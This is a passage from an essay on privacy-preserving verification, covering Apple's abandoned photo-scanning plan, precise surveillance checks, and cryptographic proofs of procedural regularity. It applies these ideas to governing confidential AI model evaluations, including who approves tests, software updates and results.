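Apple wanted a third party to be able to verify its list of image fingerprints, but the public could not have seen what the fingerprints stood for because the images are illegal to publish. Abelson and colleagues point out that even an auditor would have to trust that the targets were what the organisations claimed. Within 48 hours of the matching method's code being published, anonymous people had also created pictures with the same fingerprints as unrelated pictures. Someone could use these to flood Apple with false alarms.

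Apple delayed the launch and then abandoned the plan in December 2022. It later explained that scanning people's private storage could lead to mass surveillance, which was close to what its critics had said.

### Precise checks and broad searches

Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on structured transparency, is more optimistic. In a 2018 talk, he argued that better technology can reduce the conflict between privacy and security by replacing broad searches with precise checks.

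One of Garfinkel's examples is a thief who robs three banks. To find out who made phone calls near all three, the police would traditionally collect the records of every call through the nearby phone masts, which would give them information about tens of thousands of people. With secure multi-party computation, they could instead receive only the names that appear in all three sets of records, perhaps one or two. He also describes a method for finding tax fraud that compares companies' sales and purchases and reveals only the discrepancies. He believes the Estonian government has used it.

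He sees other advantages in giving such work to software. NSA staff used to look up their partners and exes often enough to have a slang word for it, "LoveInt", and a program is unlikely to do that. A program's error rate is also easier to measure than a particular police officer's.

Garfinkel may disagree with Abelson's group less than it seems. He wants surveillance to be accountable as well as precise, and his model is a bomb-sniffing dog. The owner of a bag can see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked. Apple's system would have worked silently, and its users could not have checked what it was looking for.

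The two checks also differ in what they replace. The search for the bank robber is an improvement because the police would otherwise collect everyone's records. Apple's plan would have introduced a search on people's own devices, where there had been none. In its defence, many companies already scanned photos on their servers, which exposes more to the company than Apple's method would have. The plan therefore looks better to people who compare it with server scanning than to those who compare it with no scanning at all.

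One weakness in Garfinkel's argument is that precise checks may be so cheap that governments run far more of them. Abelson and colleagues argue that the expense of searching protects citizens. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so the police cannot listen to everybody. Scans that cost almost nothing remove this protection, even if each one reveals very little.

Anthropic has offered to scan business customers' conversations in the customers' own cloud storage. The scan is more private for customers who would otherwise have to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days. But if Anthropic could change the software without their consent, it could start searching for things other than cyberattacks. Customers would need to know what the software looks for and be able to refuse changes to it.

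### Proof that everyone faced the same rule

Even a check that nobody misuses may seem illegitimate to the people it affects if its rules are secret. In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), a law review article about automated decisions, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that technical proof can sometimes do more for fairness than disclosure. A post about their work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), focuses on "procedural regularity", which means an organisation announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. The organisation can prove that it has done this while keeping part of the rule secret.

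Suppose a tax agency uses a secret formula to choose whom to investigate. Publishing the formula would help people to cheat, but if it stays secret, an official could use a harsher one against a political opponent. The agency could prevent this in four steps:

1. Before anyone files a tax return, it publishes a commitment to the formula.
2. It applies the formula to each return and records a commitment to the result.
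3. It gives each taxpayer a zero-knowledge proof that the result came from the committed formula and that person's own return.
4. If someone sues, a court can order the agency to reveal the formula to a judge, who can check it against the commitment.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract for a talk on the same approach, describes a public log of such commitments and proofs. According to the abstract, the log gives immediate assurance that every decision followed the same policy and provides evidence for later investigations.

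Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because the causes of bias often lie in society, not in the code. For example, if the tax agency used to investigate immigrants more often than other people, it will have found more of their mistakes. A formula based on those records may continue the pattern even though every proof is valid.

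Kim is right about the limits of such proofs. The 2016 post presents procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination and does not claim that the proofs settle whether a rule is fair. An investigator who tests a formula for bias needs to know that the agency uses that formula. The same problem arises in AI oversight, where a tester needs to know that the tested model is the one deployed.

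### Reasons as well as proof

Another criticism is that the public is owed reasons, not only a verdict. A valid proof shows a taxpayer that the agency applied the same formula to her return as to everyone else's, but not whether the formula counted her charitable donations as suspicious, so she cannot argue that it shouldn't have. Voters also cannot judge whether the formula is good.

The agency could give her some reasons without publishing the formula, such as which two entries on her return mattered most. But if thousands of people compared their explanations, they might work out much of the formula, just as a regulator can find an exact figure by asking enough yes-or-no questions. The agency would have to choose between giving fuller reasons and keeping the formula hard to cheat.

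The conflict is often milder in AI oversight, because many of the reasons are not trade secrets. If an evaluator announces only that a model "passed", the public does not know which dangers the test covered, how much risk counted as acceptable, or who decided that. A developer may have grounds for hiding the exact pass mark, but it could still publish who set it and why they thought the remaining risk was worth taking, without helping a rival copy the model.

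### Who sets the flow?

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can serve bad purposes. A company could train an algorithm on people's online activity without seeing any of it, protect the results with differential privacy, and then use what it had learned to manipulate those people, all without breaking any technical guarantee. They write that when someone describes an information flow as ideal, one must always ask, "ideal for whom?" The designers of a system may want something very different from what its users want.

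Their paper is mostly about how to enforce a flow, and leaves open who should choose it. But its definition of flow governance is demanding, because it requires that everyone with a legitimate concern about how others use the information have a guarantee that the flow will respect the intended use. In the Gemini trial, only the developer and the evaluator had to approve the code, and they could also choose who received the result. That seems fine for a trial, but if a company's permission to release a dangerous model depends on a test, the public has a legitimate concern too.

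The parties would need to settle at least five matters before such a test. The middle column of the table lists who might have to agree.

| Decision | Who might have to agree | What could happen if the developer decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to test for | The evaluator and a regulator | It leaves out the ones it expects to do badly on |
| Which changes to the model require a new test | The evaluator and a regulator | It releases a version that nobody has tested |
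| Who receives the results | The developer, the evaluator and a group that represents the public | The public hears only about good results |
| Changes to the software that runs the test | Everyone whose secrets it handles | An update copies the evaluator's questions |
| When to stop | The developer and the evaluator, with the reason made public | It ends a test that is going badly |

Secret sharing can enforce some of these rules, for example by giving each party a veto over new software, but not the rule about stopping the check, because whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off. The other parties can only insist that the host explain why.

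Software updates are the hardest part to govern. Abelson and colleagues note that complex systems may need dozens of security fixes every month. If every party has to approve each fix, serious flaws will remain open while they deliberate. If the supplier can install updates alone, it can change what the system does, and so can anyone who takes control of its update server. French and Dutch police took control of the update server of Encrochat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, and used an altered version of the app to intercept users' messages.

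One possible compromise would let the supplier install urgent fixes immediately, provided that it publishes a fingerprint of each version and any party can halt the test until someone has reviewed the new version. Changes to the questions or the recipients would still need everyone's consent. Gosler's experiment suggests that reviewers might miss a change of purpose disguised as a fix, but the supplier would still leave a permanent record of the version it installed.

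Some of what the parties have to approve will be too dangerous to publish. Abelson and colleagues thought that a proper audit of Apple's list would require legal protection for the experts who examined the illegal images, and that these experts should be willing to challenge what they found. Similarly, a few specialists with security clearance could read secret test questions about biological weapons and report whether they were relevant and fair.

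Somebody also has to choose the parties. Cryptography can give a consumer group a veto, but it cannot show that the group represents consumers, and a developer that picks the group will probably choose a friendly one. A legislature could name the groups instead, which would give its voters some influence over the test, but a model released worldwide would also affect people in other countries, who cannot vote for that legislature.
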